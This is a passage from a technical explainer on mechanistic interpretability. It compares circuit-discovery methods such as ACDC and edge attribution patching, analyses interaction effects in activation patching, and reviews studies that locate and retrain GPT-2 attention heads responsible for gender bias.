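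KL(G ‖ H without the edge) − KL(G ‖ H) < τ

A higher τ gives a smaller circuit. Conmy and colleagues tried ACDC on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and these edges covered all five types of component in their circuit.

ACDC resembles the greedy search of 2020 run in reverse. It starts with everything and removes edges, while Vig and colleagues added heads one by one. Selecting 68 of the 32,491 edges with their procedure would take about 2.2 million tests for each pair of prompts, whereas ACDC tests each edge at most once. But ACDC never reconsiders a removal, and in one of Conmy and colleagues' experiments the order in which it tried the edges changed the result.

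The greedy search looked for heads that change the bias measure as much as possible, so a set's effect could exceed the total effect. ACDC instead looks for a set of edges that preserves the model's predictions, so a circuit that exaggerates the behaviour counts as a poor match.

Even so, ACDC tended to miss the negative name movers. With the logit difference as its metric, it did not recover them at all, which makes sense because removing a head that lowers the logit difference improves the score. With the KL divergence, it found them only at very small thresholds.

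The results also depended heavily on the replacement values. On two tiny transformers built to run known algorithms, ACDC did badly with counterfactual activations but recovered the exact circuits when it set edges to zero. The correct circuits in language models aren't known, so Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC's results with circuits that people had found by hand, including one with 1,041 edges for the indirect object task. They warned that these circuits probably include unnecessary edges and omit important ones.

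### Estimating effects from gradients

Wu and Barez count two model runs for each edge that an experimenter patches exactly, one with the patch and one without. Even if the experimenter reuses the unpatched run, patching every edge in GPT-2 small takes more than 32,000 runs for each pair of prompts. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which is small by current standards, has 386,713 edges.

Attribution patching avoids most of these runs by estimating the effects. If a is an activation in the original run, a′ its value in the counterfactual run and L the output measure, then

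effect of patching ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂L/∂a

The gradient ∂L/∂a is the rate at which the output changes with small changes in the activation. Multiplying it by the full change in the activation gives a first-order approximation of the change in the output, which is exact if the output is linear in the activation. A single backward run gives the gradients for all activations, so the whole calculation takes two forward runs and one backward run, however many components the model has.

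According to the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), Syed and colleagues extended attribution patching to the edges between components, and Hanna and colleagues then added integrated gradients to make the resulting circuits more faithful. Edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies the change in the sending component's output by the gradient at the receiving component's input.

In the invented network, the exact effect of the edge between the two components was 33. The second component squares its input, which is 4 in the original run, so the gradient there is 2 × 4 = 8. The first component's output changes by 3, so EAP estimates the effect as 3 × 8 = 24. The estimate is too low because the curve gets steeper as the input grows. The error can be worse in a real model. If the output is flat near the original activation, the gradient is zero, and an important edge can get a score of zero.

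EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the gradient over several inputs between the two prompts. Let x and x′ be the token embeddings of the original and counterfactual prompts. Let a(u) and a′(u) be the outputs of component u in the two runs, and in(v) the input of a later component v. The score of the edge from u to v is

score(u → v) = (a′(u) − a(u)) · (1/m) Σ ∂L(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)) / ∂in(v)

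where the sum runs from k = 1 to m. With m = 1 the formula uses only the gradient on the original prompt, as EAP does. Veloso and Schütze (2026), in *GKnow*, use m = 5. Wu and Barez subtract the two outputs in the opposite order, which reverses the sign of every score.

In the invented network, five steps give inputs of 1.8, 1.6, 1.4, 1.2 and 1. The average gradient is 11.2 and the score is 33.6, very close to the exact 33. This is partly luck, since with more steps the score approaches 36 rather than 33, because EAP-IG moves the whole input towards the counterfactual while exact patching changes only one edge. Even 36 is a better estimate than 24.

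The searches compare as follows on GPT-2 small:

| Search | What it selects | How it selects | Cost for one pair of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k (2020) | heads | tests each alone | 144 tests |
| Greedy (2020) | heads | adds the best remaining head | 1,395 tests for ten heads |
| ACDC | edges | removes edges that make little difference | up to 32,491 tests |
| EAP | edges | estimates each effect from one gradient | 2 forward runs, 1 backward |
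| EAP-IG, five steps | edges | estimates each effect from an average gradient | about 7 forward runs, 5 backward |

Once each edge has a score, the simplest way to build a circuit is to take the highest-scoring edges. This is the top-k search from 2020, applied to edges instead of heads and using estimated effects. It has the same weakness, because the combined effect of two edges may not equal the sum of their separate effects. A common variant starts at the output and adds only edges that lead into a component already in the circuit, so every selected edge has a path to the output.

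### Benchmarks and consistency

In 2025, Aaron Mueller and other researchers released the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), partly to compare such methods on common tasks. Veloso and Schütze report that EAP-IG performed best on MIB's circuit track, and Wu and Barez chose it for the same reason. One of MIB's measures is how close a circuit's performance is to the model's. A method can score well on this measure even if other circuits also perform the task, or if a person would find a different one by hand.

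Wu and Barez found that the usual faithfulness formula gives misleading results on less artificial tasks. They gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct a multiple-choice question about marketing and scored its answer by the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the wrong ones. The model scored −0.04 on the original question and −0.16 on the counterfactual, and a circuit of 5,000 edges scored 0.10. The formula gives this circuit a faithfulness of more than 2, which would mean it recovered over 200% of the behaviour. Their alternative, which ranges from 0 to 1 and treats a deviation in either direction as an error, gives it a 0.

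They also showed that a circuit for a task may account poorly for individual prompts. EAP-IG found a 1,000-edge circuit for the indirect object task that recovered roughly 65% of GPT-2 small's performance across the dataset. When they ran EAP-IG on one sentence at a time, the resulting circuits recovered less than 50% on average, even though each only had to work for its own sentence. For one sentence, EAP-IG found no small, faithful circuit from the original wording but did find some from paraphrases. Wu and Barez attribute such failures to noisy gradients and to ignoring how edges combine.

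They used this finding to improve the search, generating several candidate circuits and keeping the best. On questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, circuits with 1.3% of the edges recovered about 60% of the model's performance on average. On the astronomy questions, plain EAP-IG needed about 26% of the edges just to beat a random selection. So small circuits exist for these questions, but a search that keeps the most faithful of many candidates may pick one that scores well by chance.

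The choice of counterfactual prompts causes a similar problem. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that different counterfactuals for the same task can lead to systematically different circuits, and that circuits found with one template do not always carry over to paraphrases. They propose a method for finding important components without counterfactual prompts. For each example, they average the gradients with respect to the model's weights over several paraphrases, so that differences in wording tend to cancel. They then look for directions that the gradients of many examples share, and rank each component by how much it contributes to those directions.

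On twelve tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, the method matched or outperformed EAP and its variants. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, every head in its top ten belonged to the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found. The group still used counterfactual prompts to test how much the selected components matter. The method ranks attention heads and MLP weight matrices instead of edges, so it does not show which component sends information to which.

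## When the effects of separate components do not add up

A ranking of heads or edges by their separate effects is a good guide to a circuit only if those effects roughly add up when several components are patched at once. In the longer version of their study, Vig and colleagues found that the effects of attention heads nearly added up, but neurons had a joint effect many times larger than the sum of their separate effects. They also checked whether the direct and indirect effects of one component add up to the total effect, which need not happen in a nonlinear model.

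### Heads and neurons in the 2020 study

On Winobias, Vig and colleagues replaced the attention weights of one head at a time and summed the indirect effects. They then measured the joint effect by replacing the weights of all heads at once. The sum differed from the joint effect by 0.7% to 11.3%, depending on the model. They concluded that heads mostly work independently and capture different aspects of gender bias.

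The direct and indirect effects also nearly summed to the total effect, for the ten strongest heads in GPT-2 small and for all heads together. The group called this surprising in such a nonlinear model. When they replaced all heads' weights at once, the indirect effect was larger than the direct effect in every model except DistilGPT2, so most of the effect of changing the pronoun passed through the attention weights.

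By contrast, the separate effects of the neurons in GPT-2 small summed to 4.0 on the Professions dataset, while replacing all the neurons together had an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues inferred that neurons amplify one another's effects.

### Effects that multiply

The outcome measure can produce such a gap by itself. Suppose replacing either of two neurons doubles the ratio of "he" to "she", whatever the other neuron does. Each has a proportional effect of 2 − 1 = 1, so the separate effects sum to 2. Replacing both multiplies the ratio by four, which is a joint effect of 3. This looks like synergy, even though the neurons don't influence each other. On a log scale, each replacement adds log 2 ≈ 0.69 to the logit difference, and replacing both adds 2 log 2 ≈ 1.39, which is the sum of the separate effects.

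When many small effects multiply, their joint effect can be far larger than their sum. If 475 neurons each raise the ratio by 1%, their separate effects sum to 4.75. Together they multiply the ratio by 1.01^475 ≈ 113, a joint effect of about 112, which is close to what Vig and colleagues measured in GPT-2 small.

Their published averages allow a rough check. A small proportional effect is almost equal to the change it makes in the logit difference, so the sum of many small effects can be compared with the logarithm of the joint change:

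| Model | Sum of separate effects | Joint effect | log(1 + joint effect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT2 | 6.8 | 130.9 | 4.9 |
| GPT-2 small | 4.0 | 112.3 | 4.7 |
| GPT-2 medium | 3.5 | 116.0 | 4.8 |
| GPT-2 large | 2.1 | 96.9 | 4.6 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.9 | 225.2 | 5.4 |

In GPT-2 small, the joint effect is 28 times the sum on the original scale but only about 1.2 times the sum on the log scale. In GPT-2 large it is still about twice the sum.

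This doesn't prove that neurons act independently, because the logarithm of an average is not the average of the logarithms, and the sums count some information more than once. Replacing the embedding alone produces the total effect. If effects added perfectly on a log scale, the embedding's 768 neurons would therefore account for the whole joint effect, and the later layers should push the sum above it. In four of the five models the sum is below the joint effect, so some real synergy may remain, although the ratio probably explains most of the reported gap.

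The same arithmetic helps explain why the heads looked independent. The total effect on Winobias in GPT-2 small is 0.25, and log 1.25 is 0.22, so adding and multiplying give nearly the same answer. The contrast between heads and neurons may reflect the size of the effects on two different datasets more than how heads and neurons work.

Vig and colleagues reported that their results were robust to three other outcome measures, but they didn't show this for synergy, because they don't compare summed and joint effects in their appendix on these measures. One of the three uses the logarithms of the pronouns' rescaled probabilities but drops the sign, so it is not the logit difference.

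The two neurons that each double the ratio can even look redundant on a probability scale. If "he" and "she" start at 50% each, either neuron alone raises "he" to 67%. Both together raise it to 80%, which is less than the 83% predicted by adding their separate effects.

Logit differences avoid these distortions, but effects measured with them still may not add up. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer logit differences for their additivity, but acknowledge that it fails when a component's output depends on the logit difference that earlier components produced.

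### The interaction term

Vaidvanathan and colleagues studied failures of addition that remain when the outcome is a logit difference. Their explanation, which they published in June 2026 and revised that November, uses a quantity from epidemiology. As before, let 0 stand for the original text, 1 for the counterfactual text and Z for the component's activation. Subtracting the direct and indirect effects from the total effect leaves

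interaction = total effect − direct effect − indirect effect

= Y(1, Z(1)) − Y(1, Z(0)) − Y(0, Z(1)) + Y(0, Z(0))

Epidemiologists call this the mediated interaction. Tyler VanderWeele divided a total effect into four parts, including this one, and *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives the same four-term formula.

In the invented aspirin table, the interaction was zero because aspirin added 10 percentage points to recovery with or without the drug. If aspirin instead added 30 points for patients on the drug, the total effect would be 39 points, the direct effect 24 and the indirect effect still 5. The remaining 10 points would be the interaction, which would come from patients who take aspirin because of the drug and benefit more from it because they are on the drug.

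If the interaction is zero, moving two terms to the other side gives

Y(1, Z(1)) − Y(1, Z(0)) = Y(0, Z(1)) − Y(0, Z(0))

This is the no-interaction condition that Vig and colleagues stated in 2020. It means that changing the component's activation has the same effect in both texts. They proved that if the condition holds for every prompt, the direct and indirect effects sum to the total effect. This remains true after dividing by the baseline ratio and averaging over prompts, as their proportional measure requires.

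They then calculated both sides of the condition for every attention head and every prompt in Winobias. A straight line fitted to the results had a slope of 1.04 and an intercept of 0.00, and accounted for 78% of the variation. The condition therefore held well on average but less reliably for individual heads and prompts. They reported no such test for individual neurons. When an experimenter replaces all neurons at the profession word, the condition holds trivially because the direct effect is zero.

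Small effects make the condition easier to meet on the proportional scale. If a component and the rest of the model each multiply the ratio, and their proportional effects are n and d, the total effect is

(1 + n)(1 + d) − 1 = n + d + nd

The interaction is nd. With n = 0.05 and d = 0.2 it is 0.01, but with n = 5 and d = 10 it is 50. On the log scale it is zero in both cases. An interaction therefore always depends on the outcome measure, as does synergy between neurons.

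### Why every component has a bypass

An interaction requires a second route from the input to the output, and residual connections provide one around every component in a transformer. An attention head adds its output h to r, the sum of what earlier layers have written to the residual stream and the outputs of the other heads in the same layer. For an MLP, r is the stream that the MLP takes as input. Later layers receive only the sum r + h. Patching h leaves r at its value for the current input.

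The small invented network from the explanation of path patching, whose components add 3x and then the square of the stream, can show the result. With x = 1 as the original input and x = 2 as the counterfactual, an experimenter can patch the first component in either direction:

| Run | Bypass (r) | First component (h) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 3 | 4 + 4² = 20 |
| Counterfactual | 2 | 6 | 8 + 8² = 72 |
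| Original, first component patched | 1 | 6 | 7 + 7² = 56 |
| Counterfactual, first component patched | 2 | 3 | 5 + 5² = 30 |

The total effect is 52, the indirect effect is 36 and the direct effect is 10. The remaining 6 is the interaction. It arises because the second component squares the whole stream, so the same change in the first component has a larger effect when the bypass carries a larger number.

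Vaidvanathan and colleagues derived an approximation for the general case:

interaction ≈ δh · H · δr

Here δh is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, and δr is the change in the bypass. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the outcome with respect to the stream, which describes how the gradient changes with the stream. In the invented network, δh is 3, δr is 1 and the second derivative is 2, so the approximation gives 6. This is exact because the output is a quadratic function of the stream.

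According to this formula, the interaction disappears if the component or its bypass has the same value in both runs, or if the rest of the model is linear in the relevant region. A real transformer is not linear throughout, because of softmax, layer normalisation and the functions inside its MLPs. For six heads involved in the indirect object task, Vaidvanathan and colleagues moved the activation gradually from one value to the other and found that the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance.

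The measured interactions were very small in transformers that researchers had compiled from known programs. Some interpretability benchmarks use such models because the correct circuits are known. A method could do well on these benchmarks and still fail on a trained model with large interactions.

### Pure and total indirect effects

The two quantities that researchers call the natural indirect effect differ by exactly this interaction. In the terms listed by *Decomposition of Total Effect with the Notion of Natural Counterfactual Interaction Effect* (2020), Pearl's version is the pure indirect effect, and the version with the treatment in place is the total indirect effect:

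total indirect effect = pure indirect effect + interaction

Researchers who use VanderWeele's terms often call this sum the "natural indirect effect". For example, *The mediating role of the venules between smoking and ischemic stroke* does so with smoking as the treatment and wider venules (small veins) as the mediator. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* avoids the ambiguity by writing "pure natural indirect effect" and "total natural indirect effect".

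Activation patching adds another complication, because either prompt can serve as the baseline. Vig and colleagues treated the original prompt as untreated. Vaidvanathan and colleagues treat the counterfactual prompt as the baseline and the original prompt as the treatment, which swaps the labels:

| Operation | Name if the original prompt is the baseline | Name if the counterfactual prompt is the baseline |
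|---|---|---|
| Noising: original text, counterfactual activation | pure indirect effect | total indirect effect |
| Denoising: counterfactual text, original activation | total indirect effect | pure indirect effect |

Swapping the baseline also reverses the signs of the indirect effects, but not the sign of the interaction, because the interaction's formula stays the same when 0 and 1 are swapped. In the invented network, patching the component raises the output by 36 in the original run and lowers it by 42 in the counterfactual run. These effects differ in size by 6, which is the interaction whichever run is called the baseline.

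Vaidvanathan and colleagues write that interaction effects have been present in every activation patching study, and that denoising isolates the effect through the component. Both statements depend on their choice of baseline. The indirect effect Vig and colleagues measured was already pure by their own definitions. Denoising also doesn't measure a component in isolation, because the component still acts together with a bypass, which here carries information from the counterfactual text. Under any convention, each operation measures the component's effect in one context, and the interaction is the difference between the effects in the two contexts.

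Pearl's rule gives the total effect as the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change, with no separate interaction term. In the invented network, the reverse change holds the first component at 6 while the bypass goes from 2 back to 1, so the output drops from 72 to 56. The total effect is then 36 − (−16) = 52. The reverse direct effect includes the interaction, so its size is 16, compared with 10 for the forward direct effect.

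Noising is more relevant to explaining why GPT-2 predicts "she" after "The nurse said that", because the rest of the model stays in the state it has on that prompt. Denoising instead shows what the component contributes while the rest of the model processes "The man said that".

### How closely the two rankings agree

Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured both effects for attention heads in small language models, using exact patching instead of gradient estimates. They compared the two effects' rankings of the heads with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order and 0 when they have no monotonic relation. In the November 2026 revision, the correlation is 0.996 for subject-verb agreement, 0.603 for gender bias, and about 0.51 for the indirect object task when the counterfactual sentences use unrelated names.

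The agreement prompts differ very little. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) describes a version of the task in which "The keys on the cabinet" becomes "The key on the cabinet". The unrelated names change the sentence much more, because they remove both the repetition and the correct answer. The June version reported a correlation of 0.919 when the counterfactual sentence only swapped the two names.

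The gender prompts also come from the collection of Hanna and colleagues and are of the Professions kind. Hanna and colleagues generated 2,704 with the code from the 2020 study and kept 986, so that each stereotype had the same number of prompts. Their measure is the logit difference between the stereotyped pronoun and the other one.

For these prompts, the June version of the study by Vaidvanathan and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.826. It argued that Vig and colleagues found little interaction because replacing a profession produces two very similar prompts. This explanation has two problems. First, the revised correlation of 0.603 is much closer to the result for unrelated names than to the result for agreement. Second, the 2020 test of the no-interaction condition used attention weights on Winobias, where only the pronoun changes, not the profession.

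The two results therefore don't contradict each other. Vig and colleagues replaced only the attention weights at the pronoun and measured a ratio whose changes were mostly small. Vaidvanathan and colleagues replaced whole head outputs and measured logits. They also changed words like "nurse" to "man", which alters the occupation as well as the gender. A rank correlation also gives no extra weight to the strongest heads. If most heads have effects near zero, small differences can reorder them and lower the correlation even if the top of the ranking hardly changes.

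### Name movers and their backups

The indirect object circuit offers the best test of what the disagreement means, because Wang and colleagues had already worked out the roles of its heads by disabling them in groups. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured both effects for each head over 1,000 pairs of sentences, with three unrelated names in every counterfactual sentence. The table shows a selection from their revised results. Positive effects mean that the head favours the correct name, and the ranks are among all 144 heads:

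| Head | Role | Denoising effect (rank) | Noising effect (rank) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9-9 | name mover | 2.575 (1) | 0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
| 9-6 | name mover | 1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
| 10-10 | backup name mover | 0.481 (4) | 0.113 (20) | −0.368 |
| 9-0 | backup name mover | 0.076 (12) | −0.024 (128) | −0.100 |
| 8-6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.214 (1) | 1.236 |
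| 5-5 | induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.082 (2) | 1.062 |
| 3-0 | duplicate token | 0.000 (63) | 0.544 (5) | 0.544 |
| 10-7 | negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | −1.249 (144) | 0.365 |

Inserting the output of head 9-6's stronger counterpart, head 9-9, into a sentence with unrelated names raises the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" by 2.575, more than any other head does. But removing that output from the original sentence lowers the logit difference by only 0.294. Vaidvanathan and colleagues attribute the smaller effect to other heads that perform the same function. Noising head 9-6, the second-strongest name mover, even makes the model favour the correct name slightly more, so someone who relied on noising alone might classify it as harmful.

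The four backup heads that most resemble name movers rank 4th, 5th, 6th and 12th by denoising, but 20th, 15th, 21st and 128th by noising. The earlier example, in which either of two heads is enough to produce "she", shows the same pattern, which gives a negative interaction. The interaction is positive when the model needs both heads.

Denoising fails to show the importance of the heads that guide the name movers. The counterfactual sentence contains neither "Mary" nor "John", so a signal that steers the name movers away from one name cannot lead them to copy the other. Head 8-6 therefore appears useless under denoising, although it is the most important head under noising. Vaidvanathan and colleagues similarly note that the duplicate token, induction and previous token heads have no repeated name to work on in the counterfactual sentence.

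Redundancy with the backup heads probably doesn't account for the whole interaction of head 9-9. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues patched 9-9 together with one backup head at a time, the largest positive interaction between the two was 0.146, about 6% of the size of 9-9's own interaction. Some of the rest may come from the negative name movers, which can attend to "Mary" and counteract it in the original sentence, but not in a sentence without that name.

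The sign of a head's interaction also doesn't reliably identify backups. Only five of the eight backup heads have both the expected negative interaction and a noising effect below the denoising effect. Head 11-2 has an interaction of almost exactly zero, yet its effect changes more than that of any other backup head when all three name movers are also patched. Head 10-10 has the most negative interaction of the eight but shows no clear change in that test.

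### Interactions between components

The interaction of one component with its bypass doesn't determine what happens when an experimenter patches several components at once. For two components A and B, the joint noising effect is

effect(A and B) = effect(A) + effect(B) + cross-interaction(A, B)

If the cross-interaction is positive, each component matters more once the other has been patched, as with backups; if it is negative, each matters less, as when A affects the output mainly through B. With more than two components, the formula also needs a term for every group of three or more, so ten heads have 1,013 interaction terms, including those for pairs. The gap of 108.3 between the joint and summed effects of neurons in GPT-2 small is the total of the neurons' interaction terms, measured on the ratio scale.

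Vaidvanathan and colleagues found both positive and negative interactions when GPT-2 small completed prompts like the earlier one about the years of a war. They ablated MLPs by replacing their outputs with averages over prompts whose starting year ended in 01. Ablating MLP 1 alone lowered their logit-based measure by 0.374, and ablating MLP 2 alone lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum, so the two MLPs partly compensate for each other. MLP 0 had negative interactions with MLPs 1, 2 and 3, as expected if those MLPs depend on its output. Since the measure is a difference between average logits, the ratio cannot explain why the effects do not add up.

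The group also used cross-interactions to explain why the faithfulness of the indirect object circuit varies so much between sentences. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders had documented this variation in 2024, including a systematic gap between two templates that differ in the order of the names. In the June version, the heads' separate denoising effects summed to about 5.8 logits, but the faithfulness measured jointly, as a difference in logits, was only 1.5. Cross-interactions of about −4.0 accounted for most of this shortfall and varied more between sentences than the sum of the denoising effects.

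This locates the instability but doesn't fully explain it. Cross-interactions are defined as the part of the joint effect that the separate effects leave out, so they necessarily account for any gap between the two. A full explanation would also need to identify which heads interact and why the order of the names affects them.

### The case for keeping the interaction term

A researcher who wants a ranking of components that interactions don't affect could use denoising or choose more similar prompts. Vaidvanathan and colleagues object to both. Denoising leaves out the heads that detect the repeated name, as the table shows. Swapping the two names in the prompt, rather than replacing them with unrelated ones, makes the interactions small, but it hides the same heads because the counterfactual sentence then also contains a repeated name. Controlling for every interaction would require testing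 combinations of components, which is impractical in a large model.

They propose reporting the interaction as a diagnostic. A large value indicates that a component's measured importance depends on the prompt and on the state of the rest of the model. Large cross-interactions indicate that a ranking of single components will miss mechanisms that only appear when several are patched together. Measuring the interaction for single components takes little compute. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small require 290 runs per pair of prompts, compared with 146 for noising alone.

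Vaidvanathan and colleagues follow Ikram and VanderWeele (2015) in this approach. In *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, Ikram and VanderWeele observed that statistical analyses often treat the mediated interaction as a nuisance, and used three hypothetical medical examples to argue that it can contain clinically important information. Vaidvanathan and colleagues also cite a 1994 study of Finnish military personnel, in which alcohol consumption appeared to promote infection with the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* in younger people and to prevent it in older ones. An average over both groups could have hidden these opposite associations.

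The proposal is best supported in the indirect object circuit, where Wang and colleagues had independently identified distinct groups of heads. Vaidvanathan and colleagues warn that interactions are hard to interpret when a function is spread across many components, because each value mixes several relationships. In a less familiar circuit, a negative interaction could suggest that a head has backups, but a researcher would still have to disable groups of heads together to find out.

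## Later circuit studies of gender bias

Vig and colleagues left open whether changing the components they had found would reduce gender bias. Chintam, Beloch and colleagues tested this, again in GPT-2 small, in *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias* (2023). They used three methods to find the attention heads responsible for the bias, then retrained only those heads on gender-balanced text.

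### Three searches on GPT-2 small

Chintam and colleagues used the sentence templates of the Professions dataset with a longer list of 299 words, which gave 5,083 prompts. As in the 2020 study, they replaced the profession with "man" or "woman" in the counterfactual prompts. In all three searches they patched only at the last token, such as "that" in "The nurse said that", where the model predicts the pronoun.

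The first search used causal mediation analysis. The researchers measured each head's indirect effect separately and kept the ten heads with the largest effects, because the effects shrank quickly after that. The second search used ACDC, which prunes edges from the full computational graph. The ACDC circuit also contained MLPs and embeddings, but they compared only its heads with the other results.

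They developed the third method, DiffMask+, because a top-k search ignores how heads combine and a greedy search has to retest every head at each step. DiffMask+ instead looks for the whole set at once. It gives each of the 144 heads a mask m between 0 and 1, and replaces the head's output h with

h′ = (1 − m) · h + m · h̃

where h̃ is the head's output on the counterfactual prompt. A mask of 0 leaves the head alone and a mask of 1 patches it completely. Gradient descent adjusts the masks to minimise

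p(stereotyped pronoun) / p(other pronoun) + λ · (expected number of non-zero masks − 10) + β · KL(original predictions ‖ patched predictions)

The first term rewards masks that shift the model's prediction toward the anti-stereotypical pronoun. The second keeps the number of patched heads near ten, with a weight λ that is set during training. The third penalises changes to the rest of the prediction, which should discourage the extreme states that Yan and colleagues' gradient search reached.

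Five heads appeared in the top ten of all three methods, far more than the average of about 0.05 expected from three random sets of ten. The methods used the same prompts, replacement activations and token, so their agreement suggests that the result doesn't depend much on the search procedure, but it is weak evidence that the same heads matter for other text. DiffMask+ also selected four heads that neither of the other methods did. Chintam and colleagues say this may be because only DiffMask+ is designed to keep the overall prediction intact.

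### Middle layers or late layers

Most of these heads were in the last four of the model's twelve layers, whereas the strongest heads in the 2020 study were in layers 4 and 5. Chintam and colleagues suggest that the datasets explain the difference, since Vig and colleagues had tested attention on Winobias and Winogender. They think that on the Professions prompts, MLPs in lower layers first add information at the profession word, and the late heads then carry gender from that word to the end of the sentence.

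Two other differences between the experiments could have contributed, though neither study varied them separately. One is that Vig and colleagues replaced attention weights, while Chintam and colleagues replaced head outputs. Only replacing outputs could reveal a late head that attends equally to "nurse" and "man" but copies different information from each.

The last token also plays a different role in the two sets of prompts. Both groups patched heads at that position, but in the Winobias prompts the last word is the changed pronoun, and the heads there have to identify the person it refers to. In the Professions prompts the changed word is the second one, and information about it can pass through the words in between. A search restricted to the last word, "that", would miss a head in layer 4 that copies gender from "nurse" to "said".

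A circuit found by Mathwin and colleagues (2023) makes such a relay plausible. They applied ACDC to GPT-2 small with prompts such as "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't", which the model should continue with "he". Conmy and colleagues describe the circuit in three steps in an appendix to their ACDC paper. First, head 0-4 attends to the name from the name's own position. Heads 4-3 and 6-0 then attend to the name from the next word, "is". Finally, heads 9-7 and 10-9 attend to "is" from the end of the prompt and use the output of the two middle heads, processed by the MLP in layer 7, to produce the pronoun.

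Patching only the last token of these prompts would reveal heads 9-7 and 10-9 but miss 4-3 and 6-0. Each study may therefore have found part of a single route through the middle and late heads. This evidence is indirect, because the model can infer "he" from "Dave" without any stereotype about occupations, and a stereotype could take a different route. Conmy and colleagues also report that MLPs matter more, relative to attention heads, in this circuit than in the one for indirect objects. Chintam and colleagues mostly consider heads, so their study could leave out much of the mechanism.

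Even a larger circuit can be incomplete without an ordinary test revealing it. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) examines a model that continues "The princess lost" with "her" at a probability of 0.586. The researchers divided the model's weights into small subcomponents and kept the 150 that seemed to matter for this word. When they masked the others, the probability of "her" rose to 1.000, so the circuit exaggerated the behaviour. When they chose the masks adversarially, to expose anything the circuit lacked, the probability fell to 0.443. They concluded that the 150 subcomponents did not capture all the relevant computation. The two largest contributions to "her" came through separate pathways, so a search that stopped after finding one would have found only part of the explanation.

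### Retraining the heads

Chintam and colleagues then retrained parts of GPT-2 small on BUG, a set of natural sentences with gendered pronouns. They used a balanced version with 25,844 sentences and equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns. In each condition, they updated only the weights of the chosen part. As a control, they retrained ten random heads that none of the three searches had selected.

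They measured bias in three ways. CrowS-Pairs contains pairs of sentences, one more stereotypical than the other, and covers more than occupations. For Winobias they used the Type 2 sentences, which the 2020 study had left out. The third test was the Professions prompts themselves. Each score is the share of cases in which the model prefers the stereotyped version, so a model with no systematic preference would score about 0.5. They also measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles, which is higher the worse a model predicts ordinary text. The table shows averages over five training runs:

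| Part retrained | CrowS-Pairs | Winobias | Professions | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 23.7 |
| Whole model | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 34.2 |
| Last four attention layers | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 26.7 |
| Ten random heads | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 27.7 |
| Ten heads from mediation analysis | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 27.6 |
| Ten heads from DiffMask+ | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 27.8 |

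On the CrowS-Pairs benchmark, retraining the DiffMask+ heads removed roughly a third of the model's preference for stereotyped sentences, while retraining random heads made almost no difference. This is the best evidence that finding the heads was useful. The searches had not used CrowS-Pairs, so the improvement carried over to new sentences.

On Winobias, by contrast, retraining random heads improved the score by 1.9%, more than retraining the mediation heads (1.4%) or the DiffMask+ heads (0.9%). None of these three changes was statistically significant. Retraining the whole model or the last four attention layers produced significant improvements, of 4.6% and 4.2% respectively. Chintam and colleagues suggest that some of the datasets test explicit bias and others implicit bias, and that a model may represent the two differently.

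Retraining the located heads had no advantage over retraining random ones in perplexity either. Perplexity rose by about 17% in both cases, and by 44% when Chintam and colleagues retrained the whole model. They present the smaller rise as a benefit of targeted retraining, but the result for random heads shows that it comes partly from changing fewer weights, whichever ones they are. The number of weights isn't the whole explanation, because retraining all 48 heads in the last four layers raised perplexity by only 12.6%. On BLiMP, a test of grammatical judgement, every retrained model scored slightly below the original.

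The table leaves out the ACDC heads because of an apparent error in the paper. In both of the paper's results tables, the ACDC heads and the mediation heads have exactly the same numbers on all seven measures. But the two sets of heads must differ, because five of the ten DiffMask+ heads are in both sets and four are in neither, which leaves one that is in only one of them. Two different sets are very unlikely to match on every measure, so one row is probably a copy of the other. The numbers given here for mediation analysis may therefore belong to ACDC.

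### Does the location show where to edit?

In the year of that study, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the assumption behind it on factual knowledge. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly, and used causal tracing to measure how much each layer contributed to each fact. They then inserted a false answer with ROME, a method from Meng and colleagues that edits the weights of a single MLP layer, and repeated this at nine different layers. Their main measure of success was

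rewrite score = (p(new answer after the edit) − p(new answer before)) / (1 − p(new answer before))

Causal tracing effects poorly predicted which layers were best to edit. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and its rewrite score, a measure of edit success, was −0.13. In most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

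The numbers partly reflect how well ROME works. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues report the same result with other editing methods and other measures of success, so ROME's high scores are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

They also designed an editing task that resembles causal tracing more closely. The model reads the prompt with noise added to the subject, and the edit has to restore the correct answer. Tracing effects did predict success to some extent in this task, but always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the tracing results to choose the layer.

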